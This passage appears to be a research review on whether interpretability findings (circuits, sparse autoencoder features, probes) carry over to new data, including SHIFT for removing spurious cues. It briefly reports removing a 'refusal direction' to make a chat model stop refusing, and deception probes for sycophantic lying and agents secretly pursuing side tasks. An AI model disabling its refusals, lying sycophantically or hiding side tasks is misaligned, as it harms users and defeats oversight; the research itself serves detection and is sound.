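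Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 strings that pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule. Sixty-six models accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, mostly accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the others.

### Attention patterns that predict the rule

Li and colleagues based their prediction on how heads attend from the end of the string. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In "())(", the only violation is the third symbol. They looked for heads whose attention separates violations from other positions on at least 80% of the strings that contain both.

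There were two main types of head. A violation-detecting head attends more to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the whole string has more closing brackets than opening ones, and otherwise attends more to positions without violations.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with either type of head on familiar strings rejected most of the new strings. Of all the models that rejected most of the new strings, 68% had such a head. No one-layer model had such a head or learned the nesting rule.

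Li and colleagues fitted predictors on 150 of the 270 models and tested them on the rest. A simpler predictor that used only depth, number of heads and weight decay had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for one that used attention patterns. But when they held out all the models with a particular depth and weight decay, the attention patterns predicted better, with an AUC of 0.73 compared with 0.54 for the simpler predictor.

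### Removing a predictive pattern can strengthen the rule

To test whether the attention patterns cause the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This weakened the nesting rule on new strings in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but strengthened it in models with sign-matching heads. Changing one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions. Both types of head were associated with the nesting rule, but the sign-matching heads seem to have interfered with it.

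This reversal appeared when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they used the familiar strings, the ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on new ones. There is therefore weaker evidence that a predictive pattern can work against the rule when the pattern was identified only on familiar data.

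Flattening attention changed accuracy substantially on the new strings but lowered it by an average of only 0.6% on familiar ones. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24, so the ablation's effect on familiar strings predicted little about its effect on new ones.

A second experiment used 79 models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while one that moves the main auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main one, so both rules gave the same question.

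Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that attend to the main auxiliary. Of the 59 models with such a head, about 76% mostly followed the main-verb rule on new sentences. The reported figures imply that only about 40% of the 20 models without one did. But ablating these heads changed the models' use of the rule by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on familiar sentences unchanged. The attention pattern was therefore useful for predicting whether a model would follow the rule, though there was no evidence that it helped or hindered the model in doing so.

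Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) had reported an earlier version of the bracket experiment under the title *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*.

### Do the two studies disagree?

The studies mostly address different questions. Huang and colleagues studied one model at a time and predicted which of its answers would be wrong. A predictor for this task has to change from prompt to prompt along with whatever makes the model succeed or fail, so a variable the model uses to produce its answer is a sensible candidate.

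Li and colleagues compared many models and predicted which rule each had learned. A head can be a good sign of a rule because the same training tends to produce both, even if the model doesn't need the head to apply the rule. They compare this to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance by correlation.

The models also differed greatly in size, from at most about 153,000 parameters for the bracket models and about 19 million for the question models to 8 billion for Llama. It would be impractical to train hundreds of 8-billion-parameter models just to learn which attention patterns go with which rules. Li and colleagues also expect random variation between training runs and the role of any single head to matter less in larger models.

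The causal tests also differed. Huang and colleagues transferred a variable's value from one prompt to another and checked whether the answer changed to match. Li and colleagues removed an attention pattern and checked whether the model still followed the rule. A head that carries information the model uses can still fail the second test if another part of the model takes over its role.

These studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. Applying Huang and colleagues' method to the bracket models would be a useful next step. Researchers could use DAS on familiar strings to find a variable for whether any violation has occurred, then compare how well that variable and the attention patterns predict each model's answers on new strings.

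Until someone does this, it is safest to treat causal evidence and predictive value as separate properties. On gpt-oss, directions that controlled the answer did not predict errors. The bracket models had patterns that predicted a rule without supporting it.

### When an effect is near zero on familiar data

The bracket experiment shows why it is risky to drop components that have little effect on the discovery prompts. Flattening the attention patterns reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on familiar strings, but on new strings it could make a model much better or much worse at following the nesting rule. A researcher who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar data but become unreliable when the data distribution shifts.

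The 18 models that judged new strings by the first symbol are a more extreme case. This shortcut accepts every valid training string but also about half of the invalid ones, so the models could not have reached 99% accuracy on familiar data by using it. Something must have overridden the shortcut on familiar data but not on the new strings. Li and colleagues think the shortcut is left over from early training, since many other one-layer models seemed to go through a phase of using it. They inferred this from the models' answers and didn't locate the circuit.

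A near-zero effect therefore applies only to the inputs tested. Before discarding a component from an explanation meant to cover new inputs, a researcher should measure its effect again on held-out data, where even the direction of the effect may change.

### Stable circuits and generalisation

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) examines how much a whole circuit changes between parts of a task, rather than whether one component predicts behaviour. Sun proposes that a model that applies one method throughout a task should generalise better than one that needs a new method for each kind of input.

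He avoids choosing a threshold by giving every edge a score. This "soft circuit" is:

c(e) = average of [L(model without edge e) − L(full model)]

Here L is a measure of performance, and the average is over the inputs in one part of the task. To compare two parts, Sun ranks the edges by score in each and calculates Spearman's rank correlation, K, which is 1 if the rankings are identical. A model is ε-circuit stable if:

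minimum over the chosen ways of splitting the task of [average K between two parts] > ε

For instance, if the average correlation is 0.7 when the task is split by the length of the numbers and 0.5 when it is split by whether the sum needs a carry, the model is stable for any ε below 0.5. Each average gives more weight to the more common parts of the split.

In the main case study, Gemma-2-2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each. Sun found a soft circuit for each of the 64 combinations of lengths and linked any two circuits whose correlation was at least 0.6. The combinations fell into roughly five groups. Sums with a longer first number were mostly in a different group from sums with a longer second number, although a + b equals b + a. Accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20%. Sun concludes that the model hasn't fully learned that order doesn't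 matter.

The differences between the circuits are probably real, because sampling noise would be unlikely to group circuits by the lengths of the numbers. But this result is weaker than a prediction made from familiar data alone, because Sun needed examples of each combination to find the circuit for it. Sun accepts that different circuits can carry out the same algorithm, but still considers duplicate mechanisms a bad sign, since a model that needs more of them is more complex and has weaker theoretical guarantees of generalising.

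A model's circuit should sometimes change with the input. Sun tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions. In expressions that contain only "not", such as "not (not True)", adding brackets never changes the answer, yet the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40% when they were added. With "and", brackets can change the answer, since "not False and False" is false but "not (False and False)" is true. The circuits also differed in this case, but performance was steadier. A researcher therefore has to know which inputs should share a mechanism before treating a change in the circuit as a warning.

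Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, build this distinction into a score for image models. They find a circuit for each class of object in two domains, such as two styles of picture, and calculate:

alignment score = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

A high score means the circuit for "dog" stays much the same when the style changes and remains distinct from the circuit for "horse". Across 48 models on the PACS image benchmark, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on unfamiliar domains. The best of three measures that compare activations instead of circuits had a correlation of 0.58.

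Banerjee and colleagues also prove that their score will rank models correctly given enough domains. But the proof assumes that models with better accuracy on unfamiliar domains have higher average scores, which is the main claim a sceptic would question. The case for the score therefore rests on the measured correlations.

### Prediction as a test of interpretability tools

A prediction based on a model's internals is useful only if it is more accurate than one a person could make without looking inside the model. Several benchmarks from 2026 make this comparison directly. One of them, *Pando*, trains language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule based on ten fields of data. AI agents see ten examples of a model's decisions and have to predict others, and some agents also receive the output of an interpretability tool. *Pando* reports negative results even in this simplified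 setting.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used unexpected behaviour from real language models to test whether agents could predict how editing a prompt would change what a model did. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than those that only read the transcript. This is evidence that reading activations is not a general shortcut to predicting behaviour, but it doesn't count against locating a causal variable for one well-understood task, as Huang and colleagues did.

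*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition on olympiad-level mathematics. Each entry receives a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still succeed on most of the changed versions. In early trials with one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on its confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither baseline intervenes on the model, so these results don't show whether a causal method would do better.

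## Do sparse features and probes found on one dataset hold on another?

A circuit search finds the components that matter for a behaviour. Researchers studying single neurons, sparse features or probes also have to decide what each one represents, usually by looking at examples. If those examples come from a narrow dataset, the description can be wrong even when the component is real.

In an early study, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that neurons in BERT often seemed to encode a single, simple concept, but that the concept changed with the dataset. Across four datasets, each neuron showed about 2.5 different patterns on average. Annotators also gave one direction different meanings on different datasets.

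### Why the strongest examples mislead

To name a neuron, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text, sort the sentences by how strongly they activate the neuron, and read the top ten or so. Suppose that one neuron responds to three unrelated kinds of sentence, and that two collections contain different mixtures of them. These numbers are invented:

| Kind of sentence | Typical activation | Number in collection A | Number in collection B |
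|---|---|---|---|
| Song titles | 6 | 500 | 0 |
| Court dates | 5 | 0 | 800 |
| Questions about age | 4 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Everything else | 0 to 3 | 97,500 | 97,200 |

Someone who reads the top ten examples will call this a song neuron in collection A and a court-date neuron in collection B. Even if they read the top hundred, they will miss the questions about age, which make up most of the strong activations in either collection.

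Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to common datasets covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along a direction tend to lie close together and resemble each other, even if the direction as a whole has no simple meaning.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a more careful procedure to label sparse features. They give a language model examples from every level of activation, along with text that doesn't activate the feature, and have it write a description. The model then predicts how strongly new passages will activate the feature. This test catches descriptions that fit only the strongest examples. But if no passage in the collection mentions a court date, the procedure can't show that a feature responds to court dates.

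Explanations of image models depend on the data too. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied methods that explain a network by comparing its outputs with the concepts labelled in a separate set of images. Different sets of images led to very different explanations.

### The text that trains the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of features from one body of text, and a researcher then uses a set of examples to choose the features that match a concept. Either dataset can be too narrow, so the choice of data can affect the results before anyone describes the features.

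In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane and colleagues used a concept with a known direction to test how the training text affects an SAE. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction" in chat models by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction makes a model stop refusing, so a good SAE dictionary should be able to express it with a few features.

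Kissane and colleagues trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. One learned from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The researchers then reconstructed the refusal direction as a weighted sum of each SAE's most relevant features. They needed more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to reconstruct it better than a single feature from the chat SAE did.

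Such a large gap would have been hard to predict from the standard quality scores. On chat data, the Pile dictionary explained 75% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 81% for the chat dictionary.

They also tested whether the features had a causal effect. For a feature with direction d, scaled to length 1, they changed every activation a at every layer and token:

new activation = a − (a · d) d

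This removes the part of the activation that lies along d and leaves the rest unchanged. If a is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the new activation is (0, 4). On 100 harmful requests, removing the chat dictionary's closest feature prevented refusals more effectively than removing the Pile dictionary's closest feature, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself. Kissane and colleagues read some of the answers to check that the model still worked, but they didn't measure the effect on its other abilities.

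They suggest that the Pile dictionary fell short because harmful requests are rare in the Pile, and a dictionary with a limited number of features leaves out rare concepts. General writing about harm is more common there, and the Pile feature closest to the refusal direction often responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The chat feature responded mostly at the end of a harmful request.

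The dictionary's training text mattered more than the version of the model. A dictionary trained on chat data with the base model reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile with the chat model. But the experiment covers only one small model, with one dictionary for each combination of model version and text, so some of the difference could come from the dictionaries' random starting points.

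### Same text, different features

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) measured how much an SAE's initial weights affect the features it learns. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets those weights.

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is what it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired every feature in one dictionary with one in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They did this separately for encoder and decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.)

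Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training raised the overlap. Even among nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Many of these had clear meanings, so any single dictionary will probably lack some interpretable features.

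The low figures come from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features. Older ReLU SAEs, which instead penalise the total activation, were more stable. Kissane and colleagues used ReLU SAEs, and chat text had the advantage in their comparison across two versions of the model, so the random seed is unlikely to explain the whole gap they found.

Features that vary with the seed also seem to matter less to the model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, but most reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable features were more often about surface details. Substrings appeared in the automatic descriptions of 39% of unstable features,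 compared with 11% of stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues then removed features from the reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features barely changed how well the model predicted the next token, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

The unstable features weren't simply noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Suppose that one dictionary describes a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another could describe the same region with these:

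(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

Both sets can express every point in the region. But the highest cosine similarity between directions from different sets is 2/3, below the threshold of 0.7, so a feature-by-feature comparison would produce no matches. Circuits can differ in a similar way when a model has interchangeable edges.

Keeping only the features that reappear across seeds wouldn't correct for the choice of text, because all 96 dictionaries learned from the same data.

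### Choosing features with one dataset

A dictionary can contain a useful feature that the researcher fails to choose. Researchers often choose features by collecting examples with and without a property, such as front-page headlines and other headlines, and finding the features whose average activation differs most between the two groups. A classifier trained on those features is called an SAE probe. If each feature represents one concept that the model uses, a probe built from a few of them should not depend on accidental details of the training examples and should work well on new data.

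Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. They trained both kinds of probe on Gemma-2-9B and, for eight tasks, tested them on shifted data. Three of the shifts changed the language of the prompts, three changed names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of existing grammar and logic tests. Logistic regression on the model's full activation generally did better than SAE probes on the shifted prompts.

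One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, where 0.5 is guessing. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded more strongly to English than to any of them, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The description "mentions of living rooms" fit the feature well on the English data, but "mentions of living rooms in English" would have been more accurate.

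Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether the SAE probes had failed because some of the chosen features tracked accidental cues. They had a language model rank eight features by relevance to the task and kept only the top one. On the living-room task, this raised the AUC on the shifted data by just 0.024, far less than the shift had lowered it. The main problem there was that the relevant feature itself didn't carry over.

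Other features in the study reflected accidental differences in the data. The search for a feature that separates ChatGPT's writing from human writing found one that responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation, with an AUC of 0.82. In that dataset, the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The feature would still have seemed to work on more texts from the same source. Removing the final character from each text would have tested whether it relied on this difference.

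### A harder test with harmful requests

Smith and colleagues expected sparse features to have an advantage on shifted data. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with about 4,000 examples to recognise when a user wants something harmful, even if the request is disguised. Some harmful requests in the training set came with a jailbreak, which is text added to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to count the words in it or to ignore it.

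The shifted set had 3,850 examples from different sources, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals. A linear probe on the full activation scored 0.999 on this set. The best single SAE feature did not separate even the training examples well. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but did worse on the shifted set. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

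To find out whether the SAEs had discarded relevant information, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. The table gives the resulting loss in AUC compared with a probe on the original activation:

| SAE | Training examples | New examples of the same kind | Shifted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

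The reconstruction seems to lose almost nothing on familiar examples, but the loss is more than 15 times larger on the shifted set for both SAEs. A researcher who checked only familiar examples would have concluded that the dictionary preserved all the information the probe uses.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the SAEs, because Smith and colleagues had used them to help clean the data for both kinds of probe. In an early version of the data, one of the best features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, because the harmless set included questions while the harmful set contained only instructions. They removed such differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned the same cue and done worse on the shifted set.

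Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the disappointing results. The dictionary may lack the right features, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model. Accidental cues may also have features as clean as those for real concepts, in which case limiting the probe to a few features would not make it more likely to use the right ones.

### Can a model answer this question?

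In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable, a concept that takes very different forms. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions in which only some questions have an answer in the passage. They then tested the best features on yes-or-no questions, equations with missing values, questions about real and invented celebrities, and another set of SQuAD-style passages.

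On SQuAD, the best single features were right about 80% of the time, and linear probes about 90%. Results on the other datasets varied widely. Several features and the linear probe did well on the equations dataset, where the model might see values for n and u and then be asked for n × t. The features did badly on the yes-or-no questions, and the linear probe did badly on the celebrity dataset.

In an earlier layer of the model, Heindrich and colleagues found features that worked well for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but they hadn't selected these features in their search on SQuAD. Combining more of the SQuAD features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better than the best single feature on the other datasets. Varied data might therefore help most with selecting features. A researcher could score each feature on several datasets separately and look for one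 that works on all of them, although no such feature may exist if the model represents each kind of unanswerable question differently.

Changing the selection dataset doesn't always help. When Heindrich and colleagues searched with the yes-or-no questions instead, results on the other datasets were often considerably worse. The unanswerable questions in that dataset were made by pairing a question with the wrong passage, so they cover only one kind of unanswerable question.

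Smith and colleagues' linear probe for harmful intent transferred almost perfectly, but the linear probe trained on SQuAD didn't. Part of the reason may be the training data. The harmful-intent data included harmless prompts full of harmful words, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting those words. The SQuAD data had no comparable variation in what makes a question unanswerable.

### Features that carry over from text to images

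Some sparse features transfer to very different kinds of data. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They used only text for training, but a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge. Many features also responded to the same concept in several languages.

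The shift from text to images is bigger than translating "living room" into French, so a narrow training set doesn't necessarily produce a narrow feature. Claude 3 Sonnet can process images, and it had presumably learned to represent the bridge in a similar way in text and in photographs. The SAE only had to find that shared direction, which it could do from text alone. When a model represents two forms of a concept separately, an SAE trained on one form is much less likely to find a feature that covers both.

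Dictionary size may also matter. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, and their largest dictionary had about 250 times as many features as the one with the English-only living-room feature.

However, they chose their detailed examples because the features had straightforward meanings, and they say these are not representative of all the features. The examples show that some features transfer from text to images, but we can't tell from them how many do. Kantamneni and colleagues chose their tasks first and then looked for the best features, so their results are a better guide to what a researcher looking for a particular concept should expect.

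### Training a probe on several datasets

An ordinary probe doesn't need a dictionary, so only its own training examples matter. Researchers have worked hardest to vary those examples for probes that detect false statements or deception.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes of this kind on role-play prompts in which the model takes on a persona that contradicts the facts. All eight were linear and differed mainly in their training data. One was trained on bare statements about cities and translations from Spanish, and it can perform poorly when the same kind of claim appears in a chat. The comparison included a chat version, in which the model is asked to state a fact and the same statement appears as its reply. This is a controlled shift because it changes the format but keeps the facts.

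*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on small sets of true and false statements, including 11 new sets on different kinds of fact, and tested them on ten datasets of deceptive answers. It interprets the results as evidence that the probes detect the intent to deceive, whatever the statement is about. If that is right, adding statements about more topics should help little, while adding other kinds of deception might help more. The paper chose the best overall probe using 50 examples from each of three test datasets, so that probe's average score isn't a fully held-out result.

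*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested how well probes trained on one kind of truth or deception transfer to other kinds in Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of five types of truth also worked well on the other four, but they failed to detect expectation-inverted lying and sycophantic lying, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. Transfer in the other direction failed too. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it usually ranked false statements as more truthful than true ones.

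A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. So the model may have a common direction for truth even when a probe trained on one dataset fails on another, because the separate probes may have missed it.

### How a second dataset can correct a probe

A small example shows how a probe can get the ranking backwards and why joint training can fix it. Suppose that an activation has two numbers. The first is t, which is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 3c, where c is some other cue, such as whether the statement agrees with the user. The probe's score is:

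score = w₁t + 3w₂c

In dataset A, true statements always agree with the user and false ones never do, so c = t. Any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 then give the correct scores, 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Training usually favours small weights, and the smallest that work are w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The probe relies mostly on the cue because the cue is the larger signal.

In dataset B, the cue is reversed, so c = −t. The probe from dataset A gives a score of 0.1t − 0.9t = −0.8t, which ranks every false statement above every true one. With some noise in the activations, its AUC would be between 0 and 0.5.

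Training on both datasets also requires w₁ − 3w₂ = 1. Only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 satisfy both equations, so the probe's output must depend on truth and not on the cue.

Adding a million more examples from dataset A would leave the weights at 0.1 and 0.3. Adding ten datasets on new topics would too, if true statements still agreed with the user in all of them.

The joint probe could still fail on a third dataset with another cue, and so could the probe trained on every dataset in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. The second probe's high scores show that one direction can fit all the kinds of truth and deception in the training mixture, but not that it would detect a kind left out of training. To test that, researchers would have to leave out each kind in turn and test on it after training on the rest.

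### More datasets or more examples?

More varied training data and more examples both seem to help probes, but the evidence doesn't show which matters more. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) describes earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who trained a truthfulness probe on many datasets covering different tasks and subjects. It reports that this approach may need only a few examples from each dataset, which suggests that variety can partly make up for having fewer examples.

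In a much larger experiment, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) varied only the number of training examples. It trained probes on up to about 153,000 examples from 28 families of datasets, then tested them on AI agents, some of which were secretly working on a side task. The probes detected the hidden task better when trained on more examples. But every training set included all 28 families, so this result doesn't show how much the variety contributed.

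Adding examples and adding datasets probably improve a probe in different ways. A probe on a large model has thousands of weights, and more examples make their estimates less noisy. A new dataset corrects the probe only if a spurious cue that predicts the label in all the existing datasets fails to predict it in the new one. If the training size is fixed, adding a dataset also leaves fewer examples from each of the others. Further datasets should therefore help less once the main spurious cues no longer predict the label across the collection.

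### Reading a property and using it

All the results above for SAE probes on shifted data, and for truth and deception probes, measure only how well a probe can read a property from the model's activations. Even a probe that works on many datasets doesn't show that the model uses that property.

Suppose that two numbers in an activation, x₁ and x₂, both equal 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones on every possible input, but later layers use only x₂. A probe on x₁ would be perfectly accurate on every dataset, but setting x₁ to 0 would not change the model's answer. Training the probe on more varied data could not reveal that later layers don't use x₁, because x₁ always matches the truth.

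Removing a probe's direction can also give a misleading positive result. If the probe puts equal weight on x₁ and x₂, its direction is (1, 1)/√2. Removing that direction from the activation (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), so the answer may change even if the model uses only one of the two numbers. The change would show that the direction affects the answer, but not that the model uses both numbers.

Some direct causal evidence exists for sparse features. Kissane and colleagues reduced refusals by removing a feature. Templeton and colleagues changed features' activations and found that Claude 3 Sonnet's output changed in ways that matched the features' descriptions. They treat whether a feature has this effect as a separate question from whether its concept is reliably present when the feature is active. A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the other, much as Li and colleagues found attention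 patterns that predicted a rule but weakened it.

Causal effects can also depend on the dataset. Kissane and colleagues measured theirs on harmful requests, so we don't know from their results what the same feature does in a conversation about cooking. To test a truth direction more completely, researchers would train the probe on several kinds of deception and hold out another, such as sycophantic lying. They would measure how well the probe detects these lies, then remove its direction on the same prompts and see whether the model's answers change. They would also need to remove random directions of the same size, in case any disturbance has a similar effect. If the probe detects the new lies but removing its direction has no more effect than removing random ones, they could still use the probe as a detector, but they would have no evidence that the model relies on that direction to choose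 an answer.

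## Can spurious features be removed when the data cannot expose them?

Controlled shifts and joint training both need some examples in which the intended cue and the unwanted one indicate different labels, and sometimes there are none. Suppose a hospital took every X-ray of a sick patient on one machine and every X-ray of a healthy patient on another. A classifier could learn to recognise the machine rather than the disease and still do well on any held-out split or resample of these images.

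*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method, SHIFT, for removing the unwanted cue even when the data cannot expose it. A person inspects the sparse features that a classifier relies on and removes those unrelated to the task. The counting circuit that Mueller extended comes from the same paper, which he co-authored.

### How SHIFT works

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B, averaged over the tokens of each biography. They then took four steps:

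1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would rise if each feature were at 0, and keep the features with large effects. If the correct label's probability fell from 0.95 to 0.70, for instance, the loss would rise by ln(0.95/0.70), or about 0.31. This step returned 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
2. Read the text that most strongly activates each feature and the words it promotes, then judge whether it is relevant to profession. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née", so they rejected it. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse".
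3. Set the rejected features to 0 whenever the classifier runs. They rejected 55 of the 67 features for Pythia and 43 of the 46 for Gemma.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same male professors and female nurses, with the rejected features still at 0.

### Results on balanced biographies

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that ignored gender would match the gender labels 50% of the time. These are the accuracies, in percent:

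| Classifier | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| Neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |
| Features removed, chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 80.8 | 53.7 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 90.2 | 50.1 |
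| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

The two accuracies also reveal how the classifier did on the people missing from its training data. Let a be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. For the second group, a right answer about profession counts as a wrong answer about gender, so:

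profession accuracy = (a + b)/2

gender accuracy = (a + 1 − b)/2

For the original Pythia classifier, a is 99% and b is about 25%. After SHIFT and retraining, a is 95% and b is 91% for Pythia, and 97% and 93% for Gemma, so both classifiers still rely slightly on gender.

Without retraining, SHIFT left Gemma's profession accuracy at only 76%, much lower than with concept bottleneck probing. Concept bottleneck probing describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a probe on those similarities. Neither method needs balanced data, but both rely on human judgement, either to list the relevant concepts for the probe or to recognise the irrelevant features for SHIFT.

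### Why retraining doesn't bring gender back

The truth-probe example explains why more training on the same biased biographies helps. Here t is now 1 for a professor and −1 for a nurse, and c is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman. Since c = t in the training set, the classifier learns the same weights as that probe, w₁ = 0.1 on t and w₂ = 0.3 on 3c. A female professor scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the classifier calls her a nurse. With gender ablated, she scores 0.1, which is correct but so close to zero that a little noise could reverse it. Since only t remains, retraining raises w₁ to 1.

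This works only if the ablation removes nearly all the gender information, because a retrained classifier can again use any that remains. The low gender accuracy after retraining is good evidence that little usable gender information was left in these two classifiers.

### Where the missing information comes from

A person who knows that "née" is irrelevant to nursing can make up for the missing biographies of male nurses. On Pythia, the human choices did as well as those made using the balanced data. Besides testing on the balanced set, Marks and colleagues used it for one decision, which was to pick the Gemma layer where the original classifier generalised worst and so had more room for improvement.

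SHIFT still depends on varied data, but of a kind that is easier to obtain. The dictionaries were trained on general text, in which women have all sorts of jobs, and the examples that the researchers read also came from general text. If women appeared in that text only as nurses, a dictionary would probably not learn separate features for women and nurses, leaving a person nothing to choose between. The refusal experiments showed that a dictionary's training text affects which features it contains.

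The table makes the benefit of human judgement look more certain than it is. Removing random features barely changed anything, so most of them probably had no effect on the classifier. A better control would remove every feature found in step 1, without any human judgement, and then retrain. For Gemma, this would differ from SHIFT by only three features. If the control also reached 95%, human judgement would have added very little.

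Marks and colleagues argue that SHIFT doesn't require knowing the unwanted cue in advance. But they built this dataset around gender and judged the features themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether someone could discover an unsuspected cue. Gender is also unusually easy to spot because pronouns and names reveal it.

### Features that are hard to judge

A single feature can carry cues about both gender and profession. Suppose the one relevant feature responds only to female nurses. Keeping it preserves the bias, but removing it discards evidence about profession. This problem seems severe for neurons, since removing them didn't help Gemma at all, even when balanced data guided the choice of which to remove.

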